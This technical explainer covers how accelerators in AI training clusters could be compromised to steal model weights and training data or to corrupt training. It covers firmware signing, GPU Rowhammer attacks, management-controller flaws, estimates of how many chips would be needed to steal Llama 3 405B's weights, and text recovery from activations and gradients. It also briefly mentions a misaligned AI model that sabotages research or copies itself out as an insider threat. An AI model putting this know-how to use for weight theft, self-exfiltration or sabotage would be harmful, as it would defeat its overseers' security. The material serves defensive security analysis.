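# Compromised accelerators in AI training clusters: theft of weights and data, corrupted training, and detection

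## What is an accelerator trusted with in a training cluster?

An AI training cluster is a large group of servers that work together to produce one AI model. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training produces a set of learned numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. An accelerator is compromised if an attacker has altered or controls its circuits, firmware or board. The attacker might copy the weights and training data that pass through the chip, or damage the model being trained by falsifying the chip's results.

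Companies seldom publish how they lay out a training cluster, but Meta did for Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights. Although the model is well behind today's best models, the basic cycle of training has not changed. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, eight to a server.

### The parts of a training server

Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor in the same package so that its cores can fetch weights quickly. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM. NVIDIA lists up to 288 GB for the Rubin GPU, its 2026 generation.

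The accelerator also runs firmware, low-level software on the device itself, beneath the operating system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes three small security and control processors inside the H100 GPU. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on the code that loads after it. The GPU System Processor initialises the chip and manages its resources. The Secure Processor has sole access to an identity key that NVIDIA burns into the silicon. NVIDIA does not publish most of this firmware, so the researchers had to infer what each processor does from patents and from the traffic between driver and chip.

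The accelerators are installed in a server, called the host, which has its own CPUs, memory and operating system. The host loads the training program, prepares the data and sends commands to the accelerators. A baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board, lets administrators restart the machine, read its sensors and change its settings remotely, even when the operating system is down. Network cards connect the server to the rest of the cluster. Faster links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, connect the accelerators directly to one another.

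These parts have wide access to one another's memory, because sending all data through a CPU would be far too slow. Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write the host's memory while the CPU does other work. Remote DMA lets a card in one server place data directly into another server's memory over the network.

| Part | Memory it can reach |
|---|---|
| Accelerator | Its own HBM; host memory by DMA; other accelerators' HBM over the chip-to-chip links |
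| Host | Its own memory; the accelerators' HBM, through the driver |
| Network card | Host memory and often HBM, on behalf of other servers too |
| Management controller | Chiefly settings and firmware, including some of the accelerator's |

Configuration sets many of the limits on this access. Drivers, firmware and a filter in the host's hardware determine which addresses each device can access, so an attacker who controls those settings can give a device access to more. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on the theft of models already in service, cites an attack in which a modified driver let another host extract the contents of HBM over the link between CPU and GPU when the link was idle, without disturbing the victim's work. The paper also lists potential access by a GPU to the memory of other GPUs on the same NVLink network.

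NVLink now connects more GPUs than it did when Meta trained Llama 3, when each H100 was linked to the seven others in its server. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that operates as a single machine, links 72 GPUs all-to-all, and programs can treat the memory of a CPU and its GPUs as one pool.

### One training step

Training repeats a single cycle, in the case of Llama 3 405B about a million times.

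1. The host loads a batch of training text, already converted into numbers that stand for tokens (words or pieces of words). For most of the run on 16,384 GPUs a batch held 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, nearly 17 million tokens in all. Meta divided it among 128 groups of 128 accelerators, so each group worked on 16 sequences.
2. In the forward pass, the accelerators multiply these numbers by the weights, layer after layer, and arrive at a prediction for each next token. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are.
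3. In the backward pass, they work out the gradients. A gradient is a number attached to one weight, and it gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
4. Each group has worked on different text and so has different gradients. In an all-reduce, the accelerators add their gradients together and every one of them receives the same total.
5. The accelerators update the weights. In the simplest version, the new weight equals the old weight minus η times the average gradient, where η (the learning rate) is a small number; for Llama 3 405B it never exceeded 0.00008. Real training software also keeps running averages of past gradients, which take up memory of their own.
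6. At intervals the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the rest of the training state, to storage. If a machine fails, the run resumes from there.

At two bytes each, 405 billion weights take up about 810 GB, roughly ten times the memory of an H100, so each group split the model among its members (engineers call this sharding). Meta's software also split the all-reduce into two steps, which give the same result as doing it in one. Each accelerator first received the finished total for its own portion of the weights, and the accelerators then exchanged the updated portions.

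The all-reduce combines gradients from every accelerator, so one chip's output affects all the others. Suppose four accelerators compute gradients of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for the same weight. Each receives the total, 0.8, and applies the average, 0.2. If the accelerator with 0.3 sends 2.3 instead, the average becomes 0.7, and all four apply it. The accelerators still agree with one another, and ordinary training software does not redo the sum to check whether the inputs were right.

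### Why the cores need unencrypted numbers

Encryption can protect weights and data on a disk or a cable, but ordinary ciphers can't protect them inside a core. Multiplying two values encrypted this way gives a meaningless result, so the core must compute on the decrypted values. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it is too slow for training a large model.

In practice, the cores have to compute on unencrypted numbers, but data in memory can be encrypted. The chip encrypts data on its way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back. Some server CPUs do this with an encryption engine in the memory controller, which Gu and colleagues describe. The engine makes confidential computing possible, meaning hardware isolation that hides data from the host's own software while a program runs. NVIDIA's equivalent for GPUs restricts who may read HBM but leaves its contents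 unencrypted. Jain and colleagues attribute this to speed, because the cores read the weights on every forward pass and encryption would slow each access too much. Leaving HBM unencrypted is still a design choice that a vendor could revisit.

Encrypting an accelerator's memory would do little against an attacker inside the accelerator, because the chip that encrypts the memory also holds the key. Encrypted links have the same weakness. When confidential computing is enabled, the host driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret and derive the keys for later traffic from it. An attacker who controls the GPU can therefore read data that would be scrambled to someone tapping the cable.

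Confidential computing is meant to protect an honest accelerator from its surroundings, not to defend against a dishonest accelerator. In NVIDIA's own threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may control the host's operating system, reach the GPU's settings through the management controller and even try to load different firmware. But the GPU's security processors are assumed to be trustworthy, and attacks that open the package to probe the HBM are out of scope.

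### Loss of secrecy and loss of integrity

Theft of weights has received the most attention. RAND, an American policy research organisation, focused on it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), reasoning that the weights combine everything an AI company has paid for: computing power, data and improvements in method. The report cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, then one of the leading models, and puts the computing cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would pay only the running cost. RAND ranked training data lower because companies often collect it from public sources or buy it from suppliers who also sell to others. This reasoning applies less to data that a company commissions privately or gathers from its users.

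Jain and colleagues regard training as less exposed than deployment. Weights in training change at every step and stay within a few tightly managed clusters, while a deployed model keeps the same weights for long periods, often on hardware that belongs to someone else. They are right about the tighter management, but the constant change offers less protection, because a thief who reads the weights late in a run gets something close to the finished model, and on the last day gets the finished model itself.

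Loss of integrity means that the computation gives wrong results, such as an incorrect gradient or a weight in memory that differs from the one the training program put there. RAND's report leaves this out. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, argues that attackers' aims are widening from stealing data to manipulating what AI systems produce, for instance by lowering a model's accuracy or flooding its output with false alarms. Many of its cases concern software, such as the more than 100 malicious model files found on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, so they support the claim about attackers' aims better than any claim about chips.

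Weight theft and sabotage call for different defences. A thief cannot use stolen weights until they leave the building, so limiting outgoing traffic can stop a theft even after a chip has copied them. This limit does not prevent sabotage, which needs no outgoing traffic. Rechecking an accelerator's arithmetic would not reveal theft, because the accelerator can copy weights while still computing every gradient correctly.

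### Who the attacker might be

How much this matters depends on who is attacking. RAND interviewed some thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, reprints the class definitions and applies the scheme to research ideas.

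| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in routine operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
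| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders share a row with crime syndicates, despite having far less money, because they start with access. The budgets are round numbers, ten or a hundred times apart, that mark points on a continuous scale. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

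The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, is trying to change that. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore deals with things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware. Its acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but state that being listed does not imply agreement with the whole draft.

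Thiergart and colleagues assume an adversary from RAND's top class, with the equivalent of about 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion, years to work, and a state's infrastructure. The target is an AI company close to automating its own research, whose models other states would badly want to obtain or damage. They therefore aim to protect integrity and availability as well as prevent theft. They also count a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, as a kind of insider, but leave measures specific to it for later versions.

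The $1 billion is the attacker spending that a defence at this level should be able to withstand. It is not an estimate of the cost of tampering with an accelerator, which could be much lower. The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that compromising hardware in the supply chain is substantially harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the necessary physical access, ties to manufacturers or persistence. Attackers in the upper three classes are better placed to do it, but they also have cheaper ways into the same cluster, such as bribing an employee.

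## How could an accelerator be compromised?

An attacker can compromise an accelerator during design or manufacture, on its way to the data centre, or once it is in use. Earlier changes are generally harder to make and harder to remove. A malicious circuit added to the design stays permanently in every chip made from that design, whereas an attacker who takes over one GPU by running a hostile program may lose control at the next restart.

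### From design to disposal

NVIDIA designs its accelerators but leaves most of the manufacturing to other companies, so many people handle a chip before its buyer does. The skill levels below are rough judgements, because there is little public evidence on what it takes to tamper with an accelerator.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | How long it lasts | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
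| Design | The designer's engineers; suppliers of circuit blocks and design software | Circuits in every chip of the model | Life of the chip | Expert chip design, plus inside access |
| Foundry | Process engineers, mask makers | Circuits, across a production run or part of one | Life of the chip | Highest of all |
| Packaging | Memory makers, packaging plants | Memory stacks and the wiring to them | Life of the chip | High, with specialised equipment |
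| Board assembly | Contract manufacturers, parts suppliers | Components, first firmware | Until someone replaces the part or firmware | Good electronics skills |
| Firmware signing | A few vendor staff and servers | Firmware that every card accepts | Until the vendor replaces and blocks it | Skilled intrusion or an insider |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses, customs | Whole cards, components, firmware | As for board assembly | Moderate, with hours of physical access |
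| Resale and repair | Past owners, brokers, repairers | As for shipping | As for board assembly | Low for a crude fake, higher for firmware |
| Operation | Administrators, intruders, anyone who can run code | Settings, firmware, memory contents | From one session to years | Varies widely |
| Disposal | Recyclers, buyers of scrap | Nothing in the cluster, unless the card returns | None, unless it returns | Low |

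Engineers write much of a chip design's code themselves and license ready-made blocks for standard jobs, such as the connection to the host. Design software then turns the code into a layout of transistors, 80 billion of them in an H100. A supplier could hide a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, in a licensed block. The Trojan usually stays dormant until a trigger appears, and it might leak a key or alter a model's answers. Companies that license these blocks often can't read the full source code, and ordinary testing is unlikely to supply the trigger. But every customer for the chip would receive the Trojan, and any of them might find it.

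The foundry receives the chip's finished layout but not the readable code behind it. An attacker there would have to work out what each region does from the shapes of the wires, then add transistors without disrupting nearby circuits. The foundry uses patterned plates called masks to print the layout onto silicon, so a change to one mask affects every chip printed with it. This attack would require a state's resources or long-standing inside help.

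At the packaging plant, workers mount the processor and its HBM stacks on a shared layer of wiring. The weights cross this wiring unencrypted. Each stack has a base chip with its own control circuits. An attacker who altered the base chip or the wiring could read or change the weights as they passed. Neither part has a network connection, so stolen data would need another way out.

Assembly plants then solder the package to a board, along with voltage regulators, connectors and a flash memory chip that holds firmware. Someone at the plant could swap one of these parts for a compromised one. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 security experts, raises the same concern about cables, cooling and power equipment. It describes components from China as especially risky and recommends moving their production to more trusted countries. That would reduce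 China's access to the factories, but someone could still tamper with the components in transit.

An attacker can target a specific AI company by swapping a card during shipping, in a crate addressed to that company. No other customer receives the altered card, so nobody else has a chance to notice it. Large clusters also replace failed parts, so new cards keep arriving long after the first inspection.

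Buyers can't easily check the history of second-hand cards. The largest AI companies mostly buy new, so this matters more to smaller laboratories and to anyone who rents. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists counterfeit chips in distribution channels among the hazards. Legitimate repairs can also make a card look compromised. NVIDIA warned that some GPUs of the H100's generation could fail attestation (the signed check of a device's identity and firmware) under certain older drivers after a repair to their HBM. An operator who saw the failure would have to find out whether a repair or an attack had caused it.

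HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a discarded accelerator should hold no weights. But an attacker can practise attacks on it, and a broker may resell it.

### Firmware and signatures

Altering an accelerator's firmware could give an attacker much of what altering its circuits would, without needing a chip factory. On NVIDIA's recent GPUs, part of the firmware is stored in the flash chip on the board, and the driver loads another part from the host's disk when the GPU starts. A fresh installation of the host's operating system would remove malicious code from the disk but not from the flash chip. An attacker who still controlled the host could put the removed code back.

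Firmware configures which memory each part of the GPU can reach, though it does not do the arithmetic of training. An attacker who controlled it might give an unauthorized program access to HBM, or obtain the keys that protect the link to the host.

The main barrier to tampering with firmware is a digital signature. The vendor signs each firmware release with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key before it runs the code. If even one bit has changed, the check fails. A courier or repairer with physical access to the card therefore can't simply install their own version.

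The vendor's signing system is a valuable target. Few employees and servers can use the private key, but an attacker who gained control of the key, or inserted malicious code into a release before the vendor signed it, could produce an update that every card of that model would accept. The vendor could issue a clean version after discovering the attack, but cards might still accept the malicious one until the vendor blocked it.

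An outsider without the signing key has to find an error in the code. A valid signature shows who released the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is free of errors. An attacker who finds one may be able to take control after the signature check has succeeded. Vendors can fix most such errors with an update, provided that the chip also rejects older releases, whose signatures remain valid. They can't fix an error in the first code a chip runs if the factory has built that code permanently into the silicon.

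In 2026 hobbyists defeated firmware restrictions on two groups of NVIDIA cards. One was the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card built on the same silicon as the A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU from 2020. NVIDIA had restricted most of the card's computing power and limited its memory to 8 or 10 GB. An earlier review, niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*, found its board almost identical to that of a 40 GB A100 and judged a bypass unlikely because the firmware was signed. In September, Krohn (2026) announced that the restrictions had been bypassed, in *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt. The card now offered 64 GB of memory and 200 trillion operations a second. Krohn concluded that the limits had been imposed in firmware, with no permanent change to the silicon.

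Unlocked cards were already for rent. In July, a user in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, benchmarked eight rented cards at about 163 trillion operations per second each on 16-bit numbers. Arithmetic on 8-bit integers was still slow, so the hobbyists had not lifted every restriction.

The other group was consumer graphics cards, on which NVIDIA halves the speed of one kind of AI arithmetic. In October, HardverFokusz.hu's *Felszabadították az Nvidia RTX 30-as kártyáit* (2026) described a free tool that raised an RTX 3090's speed from 77.5 to 129.6 trillion operations a second without rewriting the firmware stored on the card. Two days later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* covered three such projects, which together worked on three generations of cards.

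These people got past firmware signing using their own cards and plenty of time, without help from a factory or a state. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to keep the limits in place, and still failed to stop them. At least for these generations of cards, it would be unwise to count on firmware signing to stop a well-funded attacker.

The unlocks are weaker evidence about the accelerators that now train large models, because none of them involved an H100 or its data-centre successors, whose start-up checks may be stronger. Release dates alone don't show whether they are, since NVIDIA launched both the RTX 40 series and the H100 in 2022. Outsiders can't easily tell how much vulnerable code the two product lines share, because NVIDIA publishes little of the code.

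The hobbyists also had an easier task than a spy would, because they wanted more speed from machines they controlled and had no need to hide. A spy's firmware would have to survive restarts, copy or falsify data without disturbing the training run, and get past attestation where the operator uses it. The unlocks make it more plausible that newer parts also have undiscovered flaws, but they don't demonstrate an attack like the spy's on any part.

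### Flipping bits in a running GPU

An attacker may be able to compromise a GPU by corrupting its memory, without replacing any firmware. GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly can disturb the charge in nearby rows enough to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets an ordinary program change memory it has no permission to write. Researchers had studied it on CPUs for a decade before anyone produced it on a separate graphics card.

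Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped bits in the memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card. Its GDDR6 memory is cheaper than HBM and sits on separate chips around the processor. They searched four sections of memory for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that they could flip. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%, while flips in less significant bits had almost no effect.

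These tests ran with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores a few extra bits with each small group of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn ECC on. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory. It also slows machine learning on that GPU by up to 10%, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Some cloud providers leave ECC off.

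*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that bit flips can expose a model's weights as well as corrupt them. A GPU keeps its page tables, which record which program may use which memory, in the same memory as everything else. The researchers corrupted a page table on an A6000, again without ECC, and so gave an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory. They used this access to read another program's language-model weights, and then took over the host.

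The last step, taking over the host from the GPU, matters for any compromised accelerator. The host's IOMMU, the hardware filter that limits which host addresses a device can reach, was on. But the driver has to exchange messages with the GPU through memory that the filter leaves open, and it did not check those messages carefully enough. Lin and colleagues reproduced the takeover on two other GPUs by simulating the bit flips, so the weakness did not depend on the A6000's memory. An attacker who controlled a GPU through its firmware might have used the same weakness. When Lin and colleagues reported the attack in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its earlier notice. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), two other teams also took over hosts from GPUs, but only with the IOMMU off.

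Error correction (ECC) had stopped all these attacks until August 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described one that it failed to stop. The attack hammered the memory much harder and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off. At that density, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. ECC can detect two flips but not repair them. It can misread three flips as one, "correct" the wrong bit and raise no alarm.

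With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent error across four sections of memory. Each uncorrectable error stopped all work on the card until a reset. The GPU took about a hundredth of a second to shut down after such an error, which was long enough to exploit it. After four days of preparation, Lin and colleagues could gain control of the card's memory in under two minutes. With the host's IOMMU on, however, only the silent error led to control of the host.

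Lin and colleagues showed that the takeover worked with ECC enabled on one card, the A6000. They could not show this for the other three because the cloud provider that supplied them did not let customers enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reported that the takeover worked with ECC enabled on all four cards.

| Card | Memory | Bit flips found? | Takeover with ECC on? |
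|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Yes, in all three papers | Yes |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | Yes, in *GPUThor* | Not tested |
| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | No | Not applicable |
| A30 | HBM2 | No | Not applicable |
| A100 | HBM2e | No, in *GPUHammer* | Not applicable |
| H100 and later data-centre GPUs with HBM | HBM3 or newer | Not tested | Not tested |

NVIDIA issued new advice on 21 August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared scientific computing in the United States, NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and using data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

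The evidence on HBM is reassuring but limited. The three papers found no bit flips on the two HBM cards tested, both of the A100's generation. But Lin, Qu and Saileshwar pointed out that earlier laboratory tests had flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. HBM is therefore not immune. The A100, H100 and later parts also correct errors inside the memory, which makes attacks harder but can hide single flips from researchers. Finding no flips on these cards is therefore weaker evidence that their memory resists attack.

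NVIDIA's A100 has features that confine a memory error to the affected program and retire damaged rows. Lin and colleagues argue in *GPUThor* that these features would not stop a takeover that used silent triple flips, but nobody in these studies produced such flips on an A100.

An attacker also has to run code on the GPU first. A company that trains a model on its own cluster does not share its GPUs with outsiders, so the code is more likely to come from an insider or, as The Next Web suggests, from a malicious package that a training script downloads. For a cluster built on HBM, Rowhammer is currently a less proven danger than flawed firmware or drivers.

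### Boards and management controllers

An attacker can get many of the same results by compromising the board instead of the accelerator chip. For example, a regulator on the board that supplies too little voltage can make an uncompromised chip miscalculate. The board also carries the flash chip and the connections to the host and network.

The management controller, or BMC, gives an attacker even more. It runs its own software, so a compromise of it usually survives reinstalling the host's operating system. The BMC cannot normally read HBM itself, but it can restart the host from different software. In a cluster without confidential computing, that software can load a driver and read the GPUs' memory, which gives the attacker the same weights a tampered chip would.

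An intruder could also use the BMC to weaken other defences. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains that administrators can check a GPU's ECC setting through the BMC, without going through the host's CPU, and refers them to NVIDIA's instructions for changing it. An intruder with the same permissions could presumably turn ECC off on cards that allow it. IAPS lists the separate network that connects the BMCs as one of the routes by which a thief could move weights out of a data centre.

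Even if NVIDIA's confidential computing is on and works as intended, a compromised GPU can read the weights in HBM, while a compromised BMC can stop the training run but can't read the weights.

BMCs are also easier to reach in large numbers. In 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let a remote attacker bypass the login in MegaRAC, BMC software that several server makers use. That June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited. The GPUs that trained Llama 3 405B sat in 2,048 servers. If servers like these ran vulnerable software on one poorly protected management network, an intruder could attack them all remotely.

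## How much of the model and the training data passes through one accelerator?

How much of the model and training data passes through one accelerator depends on how the training software divides the work. Some arrangements send the whole model through every accelerator during a single training step, while others never send more than about 1% of it through any one accelerator. Engineers choose an arrangement for speed and memory, but the choice also determines how many accelerators a thief would need to compromise to steal the whole model.

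### Ways to divide a model

Large training runs combine several methods, which Amer, Karim and colleagues (2026) survey in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models*.

In data parallelism, every accelerator stores a complete copy of the model and trains on different text from the others. A single compromised chip would hold all the weights, but the method only suits models that fit in one chip's memory.

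Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights into strips and gives one strip to each chip in a group. The chips in the group process the same text at the same time and exchange partial results within every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers. Each chip sends its activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next, to the chip that holds the following layer. In both methods, activations move between chips while each chip keeps its own weights.

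Expert parallelism applies to models that send each token through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. DeepSeek-MoE-16B has 64 of these, plus two shared experts that process every token. When the model is spread over 16 GPUs, each one stores four of the 64 experts and a copy of the two shared ones. A thief who missed one GPU would lack four experts but might still be able to run a weaker version of the model.

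In fully sharded training, each chip stores a small fraction of every layer. Just before the chips compute a layer, they send one another their fractions, so each briefly has the complete layer. They then discard it and assemble the next.

| Method | What one chip stores | What passes through it | Fewest chips that handle every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model | Its own share of the text; gradients for every weight | 1 |
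| Tensor, 8-way | An eighth of each layer | Activations for all of its team's text | 8 |
| Pipeline, 16-way | A sixteenth of the layers | Activations and gradients from neighbouring stages | 16 |
| Expert, 16-way | A sixteenth of the routed experts, plus the shared parts | Activations of the tokens sent to its experts | 16 |
| Full sharding | A small fraction of each layer | Every layer in turn | 1 |

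Even an H100 that receives all of an 810 GB model can't store it all in its 80 GB of memory, so a thief would have to save a few layers at a time and get them out of the building before saving more.

### The layout of Llama 3 405B

Meta combined tensor and pipeline parallelism with a partial form of sharding. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model, each group of 128 accelerators used an 8-way tensor split and a 16-way pipeline split, so one chip's slice of the weights averages 810 GB ÷ 128, or about 6.3 GB. The eight chips in each tensor split sat in the same server, so one copy of the model filled 16 servers.

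Most chips held an eighth of each of eight non-adjacent layers, a slice that could not be run on its own. At the end of each step, a chip collected updated weights from the 127 chips in the same position in other groups, but only for its own slice.

*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) compares Meta's chosen layout with an alternative that combined full sharding and the 8-way tensor split. In the alternative, each chip would have stored only about 49 MB of weights but received an eighth of every layer, about 101 GB in total, on each forward pass. The eight chips of one compromised server would together have handled the whole model.

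Meta rejected full sharding because it was slow. Each weight takes two bytes and needs two arithmetic operations per token in the forward pass, so a chip processing 8,192 tokens would have had 8,192 operations to do for every byte it received. An H100 can do nearly 20,000 operations in the time its network link takes to deliver one byte, so it would have spent more than half the forward pass waiting. The same calculation could favour full sharding on a faster network, so a model's layout is not a reliable security measure.

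### How many chips would cover the whole model?

Stealing all the weights of Llama 3 405B would take at least 128 compromised chips, one in each position. The chips can be in different groups, because every group has the same weights after each update.

An attacker who could choose which chips to compromise would take those in the 16 servers of one group. An attacker who slips altered cards into shipments cannot control where the operator installs them, and many would land in the same position in different groups and hold the same slices. On average, 128 compromised chips in random places would cover about 63% of the positions, and covering all of them would take nearly 700 chips, or 4% of the cluster. If the attacker compromised whole servers at random, covering every position would take about 54 servers. A malicious circuit in the chip's design would already be in every position.

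A chip may also change position after a restart, and it would then load a different slice of the model. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, so a few compromised chips might collect much of the model over several months. Their slices would come from different points in training and would not fit together exactly, though this matters less near the end, when the weights change slowly.

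NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B had a similar layout. Narayanan's slides on distributed training list an 8-way tensor split and a 12-way pipeline split for the model, which makes 96 positions with about 7 GB of weights in each.

Holding a model takes far fewer chips when a company is running it than when training it, because the chips don't have to store gradients and the rest of the training state. Amer and colleagues mention Llama 3 405B running on a single server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory in total, so the weights must have been compressed to fewer than 16 bits each. Training also involves running the model. After the main run, Meta had its models write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and trained on the best ones. The servers that generate these answers would be better targets than those that do the main training.

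Newer chips reduce the number too. Three of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, with 288 GB each, could hold all 810 GB.

### What else a compromised chip could reach

A chip holds its slice of the weights, any keys for its link with the host, activations, gradients and optimizer state (the running averages of past gradients). Meta divided the optimizer state among all 16,384 chips, so each had the averages for only about 25 million weights. A thief doesn't need the averages to run the model, but would want them to continue training exactly where Meta left off.

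According to Meta's report, programs on one GPU typically move data over NVLink by reading and writing another GPU's memory directly, so a compromised chip might also be able to read its neighbours' weights. One chip could then reach all eight slices in its server, about 51 GB in total, and 16 well-placed chips could cover the model. In a newer rack with 72 linked GPUs, one compromised chip might be enough to cover the model.

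Taking over the host, as Lin and colleagues did in *GPUBreach*, would be even more valuable to an attacker. The host can access every GPU in the server, holds training text it has not yet sent them, and needs access to the checkpoints in storage. If its permissions cover the whole checkpoint and not only its own part, an attacker who starts with one compromised chip could obtain the complete model, however finely the engineers divided it. Restricting those permissions is probably a cheaper protection than changing the layout.

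An attacker can also collect weights from PCIe, the standard connection between host and GPU. In 2021 Zhu, Cheng and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack called Hermes. They recorded unencrypted PCIe traffic and rebuilt neural networks as accurate as the originals, but first they had to work out the undocumented format of NVIDIA's commands. An attacker using a compromised accelerator could skip that step, since the accelerator is the intended recipient of the traffic.

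### Training text and activations

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. If it had used 128 groups throughout, each would have processed about 122 billion tokens, or 0.8% of the total. That is roughly 480 GB of text at Meta's figure of 3.94 characters per token for English. Each group's share was higher at times, because Meta used fewer groups early in the run and only eight for the longest sequences near the end. That long-sequence training used about 800 billion tokens, so one group could have received up to 100 billion of them.

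Only chips in the first and last pipeline stages of a group receive the text in readable form. The first stage takes the tokens as input, and the last stage uses them to compute the loss, which compares each prediction with the token that came next. To collect the whole dataset, an attacker would need a chip at one of these two stages in each of the 128 groups. Collecting the whole model as well would take another 112 chips, to cover the positions between those stages.

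The chips in between receive activations, which may be enough to recover the text. Meta's first stage began with only the embedding table, which replaces each token with a list of 16,384 numbers. The second stage received these lists before any other layer had changed them. Within one training step, the same token always produces the same list, so recovering the text is about as hard as breaking a simple substitution cipher.

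Deeper layers mix information from many tokens but don't destroy it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different texts almost always produce different activations, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from them if the attacker knows the weights of all the earlier layers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes another method that has a similar requirement but needs no prior knowledge of the text except its length. A compromised chip in the middle of the pipeline has only its own slice of the weights, so it could not use either method by itself.

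A rougher method may be enough to recover tokens from activations near the start of the model. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple attack recovered about 59% of tokens from the activations after two layers. The paper concerns models split between a user's computer and the cloud.

A thief could also record activations and decode them later, after obtaining the weights elsewhere, but the size of the activations makes this difficult. In Llama 3 405B, one token's activations at one layer take up about 32 KB, more than 8,000 times as much as the four or so characters the token represents. An attacker who wants text in bulk would do much better with a chip at the first or last stage.

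### What gradients reveal

Some attacks, called gradient inversion attacks, recover text from gradients alone. Researchers mostly study them in federated learning, where hospitals or companies train a shared model by sending gradients to a central server instead of their data.

The technique works because a layer's gradient is built from the layer's inputs. If Z is a table with one row of inputs per token, and G is a table with one row of error signals per token, the gradient of the layer's weights is ZᵀG, which is a sum of one contribution per token. Each input is a list of d numbers, where d is the layer's width. If there are fewer than d tokens, the contributions span only part of the space of possible inputs. An attacker who knows the weights can then test each word in the vocabulary and keep those whose inputs lie in that part. Once there are at least d tokens, the contributions can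 span the whole space, so every word passes the test and this method of exact recovery fails.

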